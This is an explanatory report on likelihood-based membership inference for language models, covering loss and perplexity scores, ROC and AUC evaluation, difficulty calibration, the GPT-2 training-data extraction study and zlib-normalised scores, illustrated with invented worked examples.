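# Likelihood-based signals for detecting training data in language models

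## What detecting training data means and how it is scored

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Its developers fit it to a huge collection of documents, the training data, by adjusting its parameters until it gives high probability to their text. Many developers don't disclose which documents they used, so outsiders who want to know whether a particular text was included have to work from the finished model. Researchers call this task membership inference. Texts in the training data are called members, other texts are non-members, and the model being tested is the target model.

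The simplest signal is the probability the model assigns to a text. Training raises the probability of the training texts, so a text with unusually high probability is more likely to be a member than one with low probability. However, some text is easy for any competent model to predict, whether or not it was in the training data, and most of the later methods try to correct for that.

Interest in the problem began with privacy. *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models* (Wu and Cao, 2025) traces the idea to genomics, where Homer and colleagues showed that an outsider could infer from published statistics whether a specific genome was in the underlying database. Membership alone can be sensitive. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a model trained only on the patients in a study who have a certain disease, where learning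 that someone's record was in the training set reveals their diagnosis.

*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) lists privacy alongside two uses that arose with language models. One is copyright, where an author may want evidence that a company trained on a particular book. The other is detecting benchmark contamination. If a test's questions were in the training data, a high score may reflect recall more than ability. The paper also distinguishes membership inference from data extraction, in which an investigator gives a model the opening of a document and checks whether it reproduces the rest. Membership inference starts from a complete candidate text and gives only a yes-or-no answer.

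### Token probabilities, loss and perplexity

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To score an existing text, the tester runs it through the model and records, at each position, the probability of the token that actually follows.

For a text $x$ with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, the probability of the whole is the product of these conditional probabilities. A product of several hundred numbers below one is too small to handle comfortably, so researchers take natural logarithms and add. The sum is the log-likelihood:

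$$\log p(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

A log-probability of 0 means certainty, −0.7 is about an even chance, and −4.6 is about one in a hundred. Long texts have lower log-likelihoods than short ones simply because they have more terms. Dividing by the number of tokens removes most of that effect, and flipping the sign gives the loss:

$$L(x) = -\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

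Training minimises this loss over the training data, so it is the natural first signal to check. Perplexity is its exponential, $\exp(L(x))$. A perplexity of 5 corresponds to spreading probability evenly over five candidate tokens at each step. Because the exponential function is increasing, perplexity ranks texts exactly as the loss does, and a low value of either suggests that a text is a member.

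Two short invented texts make the arithmetic concrete. The numbers are made up; no real model produced them.

| | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| Status | member | non-member, repetitive |
| Token log-probabilities | −0.5, −1.0, −0.2, −3.0, −2.0, −0.8, −4.0, −1.5, −0.6, −2.4 | eight tokens at −0.05, one at −3.4, one at −4.2 |
| Log-likelihood | −16.0 | −8.0 |
| Loss | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Perplexity | 4.95 | 2.23 |

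In text A, the easiest token had a probability of about 82% and the hardest a little under 2%. In text B, eight of the ten tokens had a probability of about 95%. Choosing the text with the lower loss gives the wrong answer here, because B was never in the training data. Its loss is low because the text is repetitive.

### The membership experiment

To say how well a signal works, one needs a test with known answers. Yeom and colleagues set out the standard one as a game, which runs as follows:

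1. Draw a training set of $n$ examples at random from some distribution, and train a model on it.
2. Flip a fair coin.
3. On heads, pick an example at random from the training set. On tails, draw a fresh example from the same distribution.
4. Give the example to the tester, together with access to the model, the number $n$ and knowledge of the distribution.
5. The tester guesses how the coin landed.

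Yeom and colleagues score the tester by its membership advantage, which is twice the probability of a correct guess, minus one. Pure guessing scores 0. A perfect tester scores almost 1 rather than exactly 1, only because a fresh draw can repeat a training example by chance. The advantage also equals the share of members that the tester correctly calls members, minus the share of fresh examples that it wrongly calls members.

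The third step matters most because heads and tails draw on the same source. An example is equally likely under either, so the text alone carries no information about the coin, and any advantage has to come from the model. If the members dated from 2021 and the fresh texts from 2024, a tester could win by reading the dates without querying the model. This flaw later proved common in tests of language models.

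Yeom and colleagues also use the game to connect membership inference with differential privacy, which guarantees that changing any one training example changes the probability of any training outcome by at most a factor of $e^{\epsilon}$. They prove that no tester's advantage against a model trained with this guarantee exceeds $e^{\epsilon} - 1$, which is about 0.105 when $\epsilon$ is 0.1.

Training a new large language model for every coin flip is too expensive, so in practice researchers take a single finished model and repeat only the later steps. Duan and colleagues, for example, worked mainly with Pythia, a family of models trained on a public dataset called the Pile. They took members from the Pile's training set and non-members from its held-out test set, cut each text to at most 200 words, and compared the scores.

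### What a tester needs from the model

Wu and Cao distinguish levels of access to a model. With white-box access, the tester sees the model's weights, internal activations and training settings. With black-box access, the tester can only send queries and use the outputs and anything derived from them, including the loss. Grey-box access is black-box access plus some knowledge of the training data. The loss signal needs only black-box access, but the outputs must include token probabilities, so a chat window that returns only text is not enough.

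Even an interface that offers log-probabilities ("logprobs") may not be enough. The tester needs them for a text they choose, but many interfaces return them only for tokens that the model generates. The tester could feed in the text one prefix at a time and look for the true next token among the alternatives that the interface lists, but the list would often omit the least probable tokens, which add the most to the loss.

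OpenAI's older completions interface used to offer what a tester needs. Its "echo" option returns the prompt along with the completion, and developers could combine it with log-probabilities. OpenAI's *Create completion* lists only three models for the interface (gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, davinci-002 and babbage-002), and *Deprecations* gives 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for all of them. For the GPT-6 family, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the log-probability settings from any request that has reasoning switched on. Reasoning can't be switched off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. It can be in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but the log-probabilities then cover only output tokens. In the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* a developer describes having relied on log-probabilities from the older GPT-4o, which OpenAI plans to retire on 14 January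 2027.

In July 2025, Google introduced log-probabilities for Gemini on its Vertex AI cloud service. Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* describes them as covering the model's chosen output tokens and up to 20 alternatives at each step. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked about their absence on Google's developer forum and was told that the 3.X models intentionally no longer return them. Anthropic has a compatibility layer for requests written for OpenAI's software, but according to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, it ignores any request for log-probabilities and always leaves that field of the response empty.

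Anyone who runs a model with downloadable weights can compute the probability of any text. Some serving software has to be configured first. *Add scores output from TGI*, a forum thread, explains that on Hugging Face's text-generation server the operator has to enable log-probabilities for prompt tokens at launch. Commercial hosts can offer them too, and Fireworks AI's *POST /completions* lists both log-probabilities and the echo of the prompt. But outsiders largely can't get these signals from the leading closed models, and nearly everything researchers know about the signals' accuracy comes from open models.

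### Thresholds, error rates and the ROC curve

A membership signal gives each text a numerical score, and the tester compares the score with a threshold to decide whether the text is a member, meaning that it was in the training data. When the score is the loss, the tester flags every text below the threshold as a member. The true positive rate is the share of members flagged, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members flagged. A looser threshold raises both rates.

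Suppose there are two more members besides text A, with losses of 2.0 and 2.9, and two more non-members besides text B, with losses of 2.5 and 3.1. A cut-off of 2.2 correctly flags text A and the member with a loss of 2.0, but it also flags text B, a non-member. The true positive rate is therefore two in three and the false positive rate is one in three. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the cut-off moves from the lowest loss to the highest.

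The area under that curve (AUC) is the chance that a random member scores as more member-like than a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The three members and three non-members in the example make nine pairs. The member has the lower loss in five of them, so the AUC is 5/9, or about 0.56. But text B, a non-member, has the lowest loss of all six texts, so any cut-off low enough to avoid flagging B flags no members either.

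The same thing happens at scale. Suppose there are 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, and 100 of the non-members are boilerplate with a lower loss than any member. Suppose also that a random member has a lower loss than a random one of the other 900 non-members 80% of the time. The AUC is then 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which looks respectable. But a tester who tolerates 1% false positives can flag only ten non-members, and all 100 boilerplate texts would be flagged before any member. The true positive rate at 1% false positives is therefore zero, and it stays at zero until the false positive rate reaches 10%.

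The figures above are invented too, but Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, found much the same in a real model. They trained an image classifier on 25,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and kept another 25,000 as non-members. The loss signal classified 60% of the pictures correctly, an advantage of 0.2. Yet among the 1% of pictures with the lowest losses, where the signal should have been most reliable, only 48% were members. The 1% with the highest losses were all non-members. The signal was therefore good for identifying non-members but useless for identifying members. At a false positive rate of 0.1% it detected no members, and it did no better than chance at any false positive rate below 20%.

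Carlini and colleagues show why average accuracy can mislead by imagining two attacks. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else, while the other is right 50.05% of the time for anybody. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first reveals anyone's membership with confidence. The AUC has a similar defect because it averages over the whole curve, including the part where the tester would flag more than half of all non-members. *ImpMIA* (2025) compares two attacks on CIFAR-10 image classifiers that both reach an AUC of about 0.81, but one catches 2.76% of members at a very low false positive rate and the other catches far fewer.

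How low the false positive rate should be depends on the consequences of an error. Wrongly labelling a text a member may lead to a false accusation of copying, whereas wrongly labelling it a non-member means missing a case. Carlini and colleagues recommend rates such as 0.1% or even 0.001%. For language models, *ReCaLL* (2024), which proposes a membership signal, uses 1%, while Duan and colleagues mainly report the AUC, with the true positive rate at a low false positive rate as a second measure. Stricter rates also require larger test sets. With 1,000 non-members, a 1% rate allows ten false positives and a 0.1% rate allows only one, so a single unusual document can change the result.

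## Loss and perplexity, and their confusion with text difficulty

Researchers call the simplest test, which flags every text with a loss below some threshold, the loss attack. They usually credit Yeom and colleagues, who tried it on regression models and image classifiers. Mattern, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2023), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Language Models via Neighbourhood Comparison*, write the version for text as

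$$A(x) = \mathbb{1}[L(x) < \gamma]$$

where $\gamma$ is the threshold, and the right-hand side equals 1 (member) if the inequality holds and 0 (non-member) if it doesn't.

### Overfitting and the attacker's advantage

A model overfits when it predicts its training examples better than fresh examples from the same source. The generalisation gap measures this difference as the average loss on fresh examples minus the average loss on training examples. Yeom and colleagues prove that a larger gap directly increases membership advantage.

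Their proof uses a tester who guesses partly at random. Suppose no example can have a loss above some bound $B$. The tester computes the example's loss $\ell$, answers "non-member" with probability $\ell/B$, and otherwise answers "member". Over many examples, the share of "non-member" answers equals the average loss divided by $B$. That share is larger for fresh examples than for training examples, and the difference is the advantage:

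$$\text{advantage} = \frac{\text{average loss on fresh examples} - \text{average loss on training examples}}{B}$$

The simplest case is a classifier whose loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Then $B$ is 1, and the tester calls an example a member exactly when the model gets it right. *On the Importance of Difficulty Calibration in Membership Inference Attacks* (Watson, Guo and colleagues, 2021) reports a CIFAR-10 classifier that labelled 94.6% of its training images and 74.0% of other images correctly. The advantage is 0.206, so this tester would guess correctly 60.3% of the time.

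The theorem gives a much weaker guarantee for language models. A token's loss has no upper limit, because its probability can be arbitrarily close to zero, so the tester has to impose a cap. For example, a cap of 10 nats (units of the natural logarithm) corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 22,000. If the generalisation gap is 0.02 nats per token, the guaranteed advantage is then 0.002, or 50.1% correct guesses.

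A fixed threshold can do better than guessing at random with probabilities set by the loss. Yeom and colleagues also analyse a tester who knows the distributions of the model's errors on members and on fresh examples, and picks whichever group makes the observed error more likely. If both distributions are normal and errors on fresh examples have twice the standard deviation, their formula gives an advantage of about 0.32.

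Their experiments on image classifiers used a cruder threshold, the average training loss, which developers often publish. It caught more than 99% of members on each of three datasets. Precision, the share of flagged images that were members, was 87.4% on CIFAR-100, 69.4% on CIFAR-10 and 50.5% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. With equal numbers of members and non-members, those figures mean that the test also flagged about 14% of non-members on CIFAR-100, 44% on CIFAR-10 and nearly all of them on MNIST, where the models hardly overfitted.

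### Leakage without overfitting

A positive generalisation gap therefore guarantees some leakage. The converse fails, and Yeom and colleagues prove it by constructing a training procedure that secretly cooperates with the tester:

1. The two share a few secret keys. Each key defines a way of scrambling an input into a meaningless one and of assigning it an arbitrary label.
2. For every real training example, the procedure adds the scrambled inputs and their arbitrary labels to the training set.
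3. To test an example, the tester scrambles it with each key and asks the model to label the results. If all the labels match, the tester answers "member".

With ten possible labels and three keys, a model that never trained on the scrambled inputs has about a one in a thousand chance of matching the labels. A model trained on them still behaves almost normally on ordinary inputs. Yeom and colleagues built such image classifiers with three keys and lost between 1.4 and 4.7 percentage points of accuracy. Once the networks were large enough, the tester's advantage was at least 0.9 on all three datasets, even though the larger MNIST models had a generalisation gap below 0.02.

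The training here is sabotaged, so this doesn't show that honest training leaks much without overfitting. And the leak comes from the model's answers to secret queries, not from its loss on the example itself. For the loss attack on an honestly trained model, the relevant measure is still the gap in loss between members and non-members.

### Perplexity, sums and averages

Loss and perplexity rank texts identically, so a loss threshold of 2.2 is the same test as a perplexity threshold of 9.03. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports the same AUC for both, 0.519, on the open model OLMo 2 1B.

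Loss and perplexity give different results only when a tester combines numbers from several models or texts. A fall of 0.1 in the loss lowers a perplexity of 50 by about 4.8 but a perplexity of 5 by only about 0.5. Subtracting one model's perplexity from another's therefore gives extra weight to hard texts. Dividing the perplexities avoids this, because their ratio ranks texts in the same order as the difference between the losses.

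The choice between a sum and an average matters more. A text of 100 tokens with an average loss of 3.0 has a summed loss of 300, while a text of 400 tokens with an average loss of 2.0 has a summed loss of 800. The sum therefore makes the short text look much more like a member, although the model predicts its tokens less well. If the members in a test happened to be shorter than the non-members, the sum would separate the two groups even if training had no effect on the loss. Summing does not cause this problem when every text has the same length. For example, *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) uses whole-sequence log-likelihoods for Pythia, whose training sequences all contain 2,049 tokens.

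Text length still has a subtler effect after averaging, because averages over fewer tokens vary more. If token losses were independent with a standard deviation of 3 nats, the average would have a standard error of 0.6 nats over 25 tokens and 0.06 nats over 2,500. Short texts would then be overrepresented at both ends of the ranking, including the low-loss end, where the tester looks for members.

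Longer texts reduce this noise, but only up to a point. Banaei and colleagues scored arXiv papers by subtracting the loss of a nearly identical model that had not trained on them from the target model's loss. The AUC rose from 0.587 with the first 16 tokens to 0.726 with the first 4,096, and including the rest of each paper raised it almost no further. The remaining noise came from variation between documents, which extra tokens from the same document can't average out.

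### Difficulty and the effect of training

Most of the variation in raw loss has nothing to do with membership. It helps to write the loss of a text as

$$L(x) = D(x) - m(x)\,\delta(x)$$

Here $D(x)$ is the text's difficulty, the loss the same model would have had without training on the text. The indicator $m(x)$ is 1 for members and 0 for non-members, and $\delta(x)$ is the reduction in loss caused by training on the text. Lesci and colleagues define memorisation the same way, as the model's log-likelihood for a text after training on it minus what the log-likelihood would have been without that training.

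For the invented texts A and B from the previous section, suppose the model would have given A a loss of 1.7 if it had not been trained on A.

| | Text A (member) | Text B (non-member) |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Reduction from training | 0.1 | 0 |
| Loss | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Loss minus difficulty | −0.1 | 0 |

Subtracting each text's difficulty from its loss puts the two texts in the right order, but an outsider sees only the loss. Measuring a member's difficulty would require a model that doesn't exist, one trained in the same way but without that text.

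Mattern and colleagues say that false positives are typically short, simple and repetitive sentences. Similar text also produced false positives in an early study of GPT-2. They argue that language models naturally assign such text a higher probability, and that this largely outweighs the effect of training on a text. Watson and colleagues describe the same problem in classifiers, where non-members that are easy to predict can be confused with members that are hard to predict.

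A theoretical result also supports subtracting difficulty. In *White-box vs Black-box*, Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019) derived the best possible membership test, assuming that training is partly random and that parameter settings become exponentially less likely as their total training loss rises. The best score is the example's typical loss under models that have not seen it, minus its loss under the target model. A high score suggests that the example was in the training data. Under these assumptions, the tester needs only the loss from the target model, not access to its internals.

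The plain loss attack requires one more assumption, that the typical loss is the same for every example. *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2021) likewise derives a constant loss threshold as an approximation to the most powerful statistical test.

The assumption is badly wrong for ordinary text, because a licence notice and a poem differ in difficulty whether or not the model trained on either.

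### How difficulty hides the training effect

A simple model shows how much differences in text difficulty weaken detection. It assumes that non-member losses are normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, and that member losses are normally distributed with mean $\mu - d$ and the same standard deviation. Here $d$ is the average reduction in loss from training, and $s$ comes mostly from differences in difficulty.

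To find the AUC, subtract a random member's loss from a random non-member's. The difference is normal with mean $d$, and because the variances of independent quantities add, its standard deviation is $s\sqrt{2}$. The AUC is the chance that this difference is positive:

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{s\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. By the same reasoning, the true positive rate at 1% false positives is $\Phi(d/s - 2.33)$. With $d$ fixed at 0.02 nats per token, the results are:

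| Spread $s$ | AUC | Members caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 1.1% |
| 0.2 | 0.53 | 1.3% |
| 0.05 | 0.61 | 2.7% |
| 0.02 | 0.76 | 9.2% |

Detection depends only on the ratio of $d$ to $s$. Cutting the spread from 0.5 to 0.05 raises the AUC from 0.51 to 0.61, although the effect of training is no larger. Even then, the tester catches fewer than 3% of members at the stricter error rate.

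Banaei and colleagues provide real values for the formula. They paired documents of similar source, length and difficulty, then chose one from each pair at random. They re-ran the final 50-billion-token stage of OLMo 2 1B's pre-training with the thousands of chosen documents inserted. The developer's own run of that stage used the same data in the same order without the insertions, so it produced a model very close to the missing one trained without the text.

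Across 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model, a single insertion lowered a document's loss by an average of $d = 0.0221$ nats per token relative to its partner. The raw loss gave an AUC of 0.519, which implies a spread $s$ of about 0.33. Subtracting the other run's loss raised the AUC to 0.767. After this subtraction, the difference within pairs had a standard deviation of 0.0309. With that value in place of $s\sqrt{2}$, the formula predicts an AUC of 0.76.

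The close match is partly luck. If the differences were normally distributed, the inserted document would have had the larger gain in 76% of pairs, but it did in 85%. The formula also predicts that about 9% of members would be detected at a 1% false positive rate, but the measured figure was 3.8%.

One reason is that different kinds of document have different spreads. Posts from the question-and-answer network StackExchange and papers from arXiv had similar average effects, 0.0251 and 0.0232, but their AUCs were 0.962 and 0.718. The formula implies that the spread was nearly three times as wide for the papers.

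### What calibration has to preserve

Calibration replaces the loss with $L(x) - \hat{D}(x)$, where $\hat{D}(x)$ is an estimate of difficulty. The improvement in AUC from 0.51 to 0.61 assumes that the subtraction shrinks the spread $s$ and leaves $d$ unchanged. But if the estimate comes from another model that also trained on the text, that model's loss has fallen too. If it fell by 0.015, subtracting it leaves $d$ at only 0.005, and the AUC drops from 0.61 to 0.53 even with the smaller spread.

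The estimate also has to be very accurate. If the estimate and the loss both have spread $s$, and their correlation is $r$, the spread after subtraction is $s\sqrt{2(1-r)}$. A tenfold reduction requires a correlation of 0.995. A correlation of 0.9 only reduces a spread of 0.5 to 0.22, for an AUC of about 0.53. If the correlation is below 0.5, subtraction widens the spread.

The errors in the estimate of text difficulty also must not differ systematically between members and non-members. Banaei and colleagues found that arXiv papers they had never inserted still gained 0.0421 nats per token, because the model had trained on many other arXiv papers. This was larger than the 0.0232 gained from inserting a particular paper. A tester who compared suspected arXiv papers with non-members from another source could easily mistake the model's familiarity with the genre for membership.

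Calibration can also remove useful information. An overfitted classifier has a loss near zero on almost every member, so a high loss is good evidence that an example is a non-member. After the tester subtracts difficulty, a high-loss non-member may score close to zero, like an easy member. *Is Difficulty Calibration All We Need?* (2024) describes how calibration increases the overlap between members and non-members with medium or high losses.

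Watson and colleagues found that calibrating the loss on CIFAR-10 raised the AUC from 0.676 to 0.731 but lowered the best accuracy from 71.2% to 65.7%. On CIFAR-100, where the models overfitted heavily, calibration lowered both. A language model trained on its corpus only once overfits much less, and the spread in text difficulty is then the larger problem.

### Why one pass over a huge corpus leaves little trace

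Developers often train language models on most of their data only once. When a text first appears in training, the model has not yet learned from it, so its loss reflects only the text's difficulty. The text then contributes to a single parameter update, along with the rest of its batch, which for Pythia held 1,024 sequences. Every later update adjusts the same parameters to fit other text.

Lesci and colleagues used Pythia's saved checkpoints to compare how the likelihood of trained and held-out sequences changed during training. Training on a batch had a clear effect just afterward, but for many batches the effect was no longer statistically detectable by the end of the first pass through the data. The effect was strongest for the most recent batches. Larger models retained more of it, while the smallest, with 70 million parameters, showed no lasting effect.

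Banaei and colleagues measured the decay for individual insertions. Documents inserted in the first 4,000 of 23,852 updates had a peak effect of 0.0843 nats per token, of which 21% remained at the end. Those inserted after update 20,000 peaked at only 0.0217, but 82% remained. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, fell steadily to zero during this stage. Early documents therefore had a larger peak effect and more time for it to fade, and both groups ended up with an effect of about 0.018.

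A model can also store only a limited amount of information. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter, based on small models trained on random sequences, which contain no general patterns to learn. Under the paper's definition, the total information a model holds about individual texts can't exceed its capacity. A model with 8 billion parameters could hold about 29 billion bits. Spread over 15 trillion training tokens, that is about 0.002 bits per token, or a little over 0.001 nats.

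This is an average, so some texts can leave a much larger trace if others leave less. The 0.0221 nats in OLMo 2 1B is about 0.032 bits. If each of the 50 billion tokens in the final stage had that effect, the total would be 1.6 billion bits, which is below the estimated limit of roughly 4 billion for a model of this size. The same effect for each of the 4 trillion tokens in earlier training would total about 128 billion bits, well over the limit. The comparison is rough because the two groups measure memorisation differently, but it suggests that a typical text from earlier in training has a smaller $d$ than the one Banaei and colleagues measured.

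Morris and colleagues also found that the loss attack fails as the training set grows. They scored it by F1, which combines precision with the share of members caught. Guessing scores 0.5 in their set-up. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the attack scored 0.96 with 19 million training sequences, 0.71 with 77 million and 0.55 with 171 million. From a fitted curve, they predict a score of 0.5 for models trained on 100 or more tokens per parameter, a ratio they say contemporary models reach.

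Repetition makes training data easier to detect. When Banaei and colleagues inserted arXiv papers several times, the effect on loss grew almost in proportion to the number of copies, reaching 0.159 nats per token at 8 copies and 0.726 at 32. With a spread of 0.5, the formula gives AUCs of 0.59 and 0.85 for the raw loss, without any correction for difficulty.

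## The GPT-2 extraction study: zlib entropy, lowercasing and smaller models

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) brought calibration to large language models in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*. They wanted to recover training text from GPT-2, an early family of OpenAI models. They had no candidate documents to test, so they generated a large amount of text with the model and used membership signals to find the passages it had copied from its training data.

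The study's main target was the largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI had trained it for about 12 passes over 40 gigabytes of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Its final loss was roughly 10% lower on the training data than on other text. At a loss of 3 nats per token, this gap is 0.3 nats, more than ten times the effect that Banaei and colleagues measured for a single insertion. GPT-2 was therefore an easier target than a model that sees most of its data once.

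### What low perplexity turned up

Carlini and colleagues first tried the plain loss attack. They generated 200,000 samples, sorted them by perplexity and read those with the lowest perplexity. They found the entire MIT software licence and several hundred copies of the user guidelines of Vaughn Live, a streaming site. All the memorised text they found this way had probably occurred many times in the training data.

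Most of the false positives were repeated strings, such as "I love you" over and over. Few people write such text, but after a few repetitions a language model gives a high probability to another repetition. The model also gave a high probability to the numbers from 1 to 100 in order. Such sequences are so common that finding one reveals nothing about any particular document.

These samples are like the invented text B, but in large numbers. Carlini and colleagues reasoned that such samples should also score as predictable under a second measure, so they looked for samples that scored as much more predictable under GPT-2 than under the second measure.

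### Eighteen combinations

The full experiment used three sets of 200,000 samples, with 256 tokens per sample. For the first set, called top-n, GPT-2 had no prompt and chose each token from its 40 most likely candidates. For the second, the temperature setting, which controls how random the sampling is, started high enough to make the choices almost random and fell over the first 20 tokens. This made the openings more varied. For the third, each sample began with 5 to 10 tokens from a web page.

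Carlini and colleagues ranked each set by six metrics and checked 100 samples from the top 1,000 of every ranking. The table shows how many of those samples contained memorised text. For all six metrics, a low score suggests that a sample was in the training data.

| Metric | Score | Top-n | Temperature | Internet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | perplexity under the largest GPT-2 | 9 | 3 | 39 |
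| Small | log-perplexity divided by that of GPT-2 Small | 41 | 42 | 58 |
| Medium | log-perplexity divided by that of GPT-2 Medium | 38 | 33 | 45 |
| zlib | log-perplexity divided by compressed size | 59 | 46 | 67 |
| Window | lowest perplexity of any 50 consecutive tokens | 33 | 28 | 58 |
| Lowercase | perplexity divided by that of the lowercased text | 53 | 22 | 60 |

One of four authors searched the web for each sample and marked it as memorised if a non-trivial part matched a page exactly. OpenAI had never released the training data, so its staff then checked all 1,800 samples against it. The counts in the table add up to 734, but only 604 of the texts are different because some metrics found the same ones.

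Every metric that compared perplexity with a second measure beat plain perplexity on all three sets, though Medium's lead on the Internet samples was small. The ranking among the better metrics is less certain because, with 100 samples per cell, zlib's 67 and lowercasing's 60 differ by only about one standard error.

### Precision on the model's own output

Carlini and colleagues report a "true positive rate" of 67% for their best combination. This report calls that figure precision, the share of flagged texts that are members. *Does GPT-2 know your phone number?* (Wallace, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021), a summary by four of the same authors, also calls it precision.

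The difference matters because nobody knows how many of the 200,000 samples contained memorised text. Suppose 590 of a metric's top 1,000 samples did. If there were 2,000 such samples in total, the top 1,000 would include 29.5% of them, at a false positive rate of about 0.2%. If there were 20,000, it would include only 3%, at nearly the same false positive rate. The study therefore gives no AUC or true positive rate to compare with later work.

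The sampling also favoured the top of each ranking. By the study's formula, about half of the 100 checked samples came from the first 250 places, and about a third from the first 100. If precision falls further down the list, an estimate based on these samples is too high for the full top 1,000.

Someone testing a given document faces a different problem, because GPT-2 wrote all the non-members in this study. Long repetition is common in machine-written text and much rarer in books or news articles, so a metric that filters it out will improve greatly on perplexity here but may improve much less on human text. Perplexity already found 39 memorized samples when the samples began with words from real web pages, against 9 and 3 for the other two sets. Even so, zlib also leads in a 2026 benchmark of matched human-written texts, which a later section covers.

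### How zlib measures difficulty

zlib is a widely used program library for compressing files without losing information. It uses a method called Deflate, which works in two stages. The first stage replaces repeated strings with references to earlier copies. Feldspar (1997), in *An Explanation of the Deflate Algorithm*, gives the example "Blah blah blah blah blah!". After the first six characters, "Blah b", the next 18 are the same as the 18 that start at the second character. The compressor can therefore write the six characters, an instruction to go back five places and copy 18 characters, and the exclamation mark. The copied stretch overlaps its own source, which works because each character becomes available before the decompressor needs it.

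The second stage, Huffman coding, writes what remains in bits and gives common symbols shorter codes than rare ones. *DEFLATE Compressed Data Format Specification version 1.3* (Deutsch, 1996) defines a standard table of codes and also allows a compressor to build one to suit the data. With the standard table, the "Blah" example takes 80 bits, or 10 bytes. The zlib format adds a two-byte header and a four-byte checksum, bringing the total to 16 bytes. A 25-character sentence with no repeats would take 33 bytes, more than the original.

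A text's compressed size measures how much it repeats itself and how unevenly it uses its characters. This is enough to catch "I love you" repeated over and over. It also partly catches counting, because a list of numbers uses only ten digits and a separator, but the method does not encode the rule that 42 follows 41.

zlib starts each text with no knowledge of language or the world. Completing "The capital of France is" with "Paris" takes as many bytes as completing it with another five-letter word that is equally new to the text. A language model finds the first far easier, even in a document it has never seen. The opening of a famous speech likewise has a low loss and an ordinary compressed size, so its score suggests a member whether or not the particular document under test was in the training data.

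zlib can refer back only 32,768 bytes, but most test texts are much shorter, so the lack of earlier text limits compression more. Deutsch reports that English usually shrinks by a factor of 2.5 to 3. A paragraph shrinks less because few of its phrases have occurred before. *ZLIB Compressed Data Format Specification version 3.3* (Deutsch and Gailly, 1996) describes a partial remedy, a preset dictionary of likely strings that the compressor can refer to from the start. The published versions of the membership score don't use one.

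Compressed size is also a noisy guide to the memorisation of single texts. *Data Compressibility Quantifies LLM Memorization* reports a robust relation between compressibility and memorisation for sets of texts, after earlier attempts to measure this relation in individual texts were unreliable.

### Dividing the loss by the compressed size

The log of perplexity is the loss, so the zlib score is

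$$S(x) = \frac{L(x)}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ is the compressed size of the text. Suppose that the invented text A compresses to 60 bytes and the repetitive text B to 24.

| | Text A (member) | Text B (non-member) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Compressed size in bytes | 60 | 24 |
| Loss divided by size | 0.027 | 0.033 |

A now has the lower score, so the ranking is right. But the ranking depends on the compressed sizes. If B had compressed to 32 bytes instead of 24, its score would have been 0.025 and the tester would again have picked the wrong text.

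Carlini and colleagues measure the compressed size in bits, as does *Gotcha! This Model Uses My Code!* (2023), which applies the score to models of program code. *Win-k* (Arkhmammadova, 2025) uses bytes, which makes every score eight times larger but does not change the ranking.

*Concerned with Data Contamination?* (2024) divides the perplexity, rather than its logarithm, by the compressed size, which can change the ranking. Suppose one text has a loss of 3.0 and compresses to 400 bytes, and another has a loss of 2.0 and compresses to 250. Dividing the losses by the sizes gives 0.0075 and 0.0080, so the first text looks more like a member. The perplexities are 20.1 and 7.4, and dividing those by the sizes gives 0.050 and 0.030, which reverses the order.

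*ReCaLL* divides the loss by the zlib size and justifies this by suggesting that members compress to a smaller size than non-members. Training can't cause such a difference, because zlib compresses a text to the same size whatever any language model has seen. If the members in some test did compress to a smaller size, the cause would be a difference between the two sets of texts. Dividing by a smaller number would also raise the members' scores, when members are supposed to score lower.

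### The bias towards long texts

The loss is an average per token, while the compressed size is a total for the whole text. Doubling a text's length roughly doubles its compressed size and leaves the loss about the same. This roughly halves the score, which makes long texts look like members.

Suppose that a member of 200 tokens compresses to 400 bytes, and a non-member of 400 tokens from the same source compresses to 800. Both would have a loss of 3.0 if the model had seen neither, but training has cut the member's to 2.9. Dividing loss by compressed size gives 0.0073 for the member and 0.0038 for the non-member. Since a lower score suggests membership, the non-member is ranked as the more likely member by a wide margin. A single pass over the data could not plausibly lower the member's loss enough to reverse the ranking.

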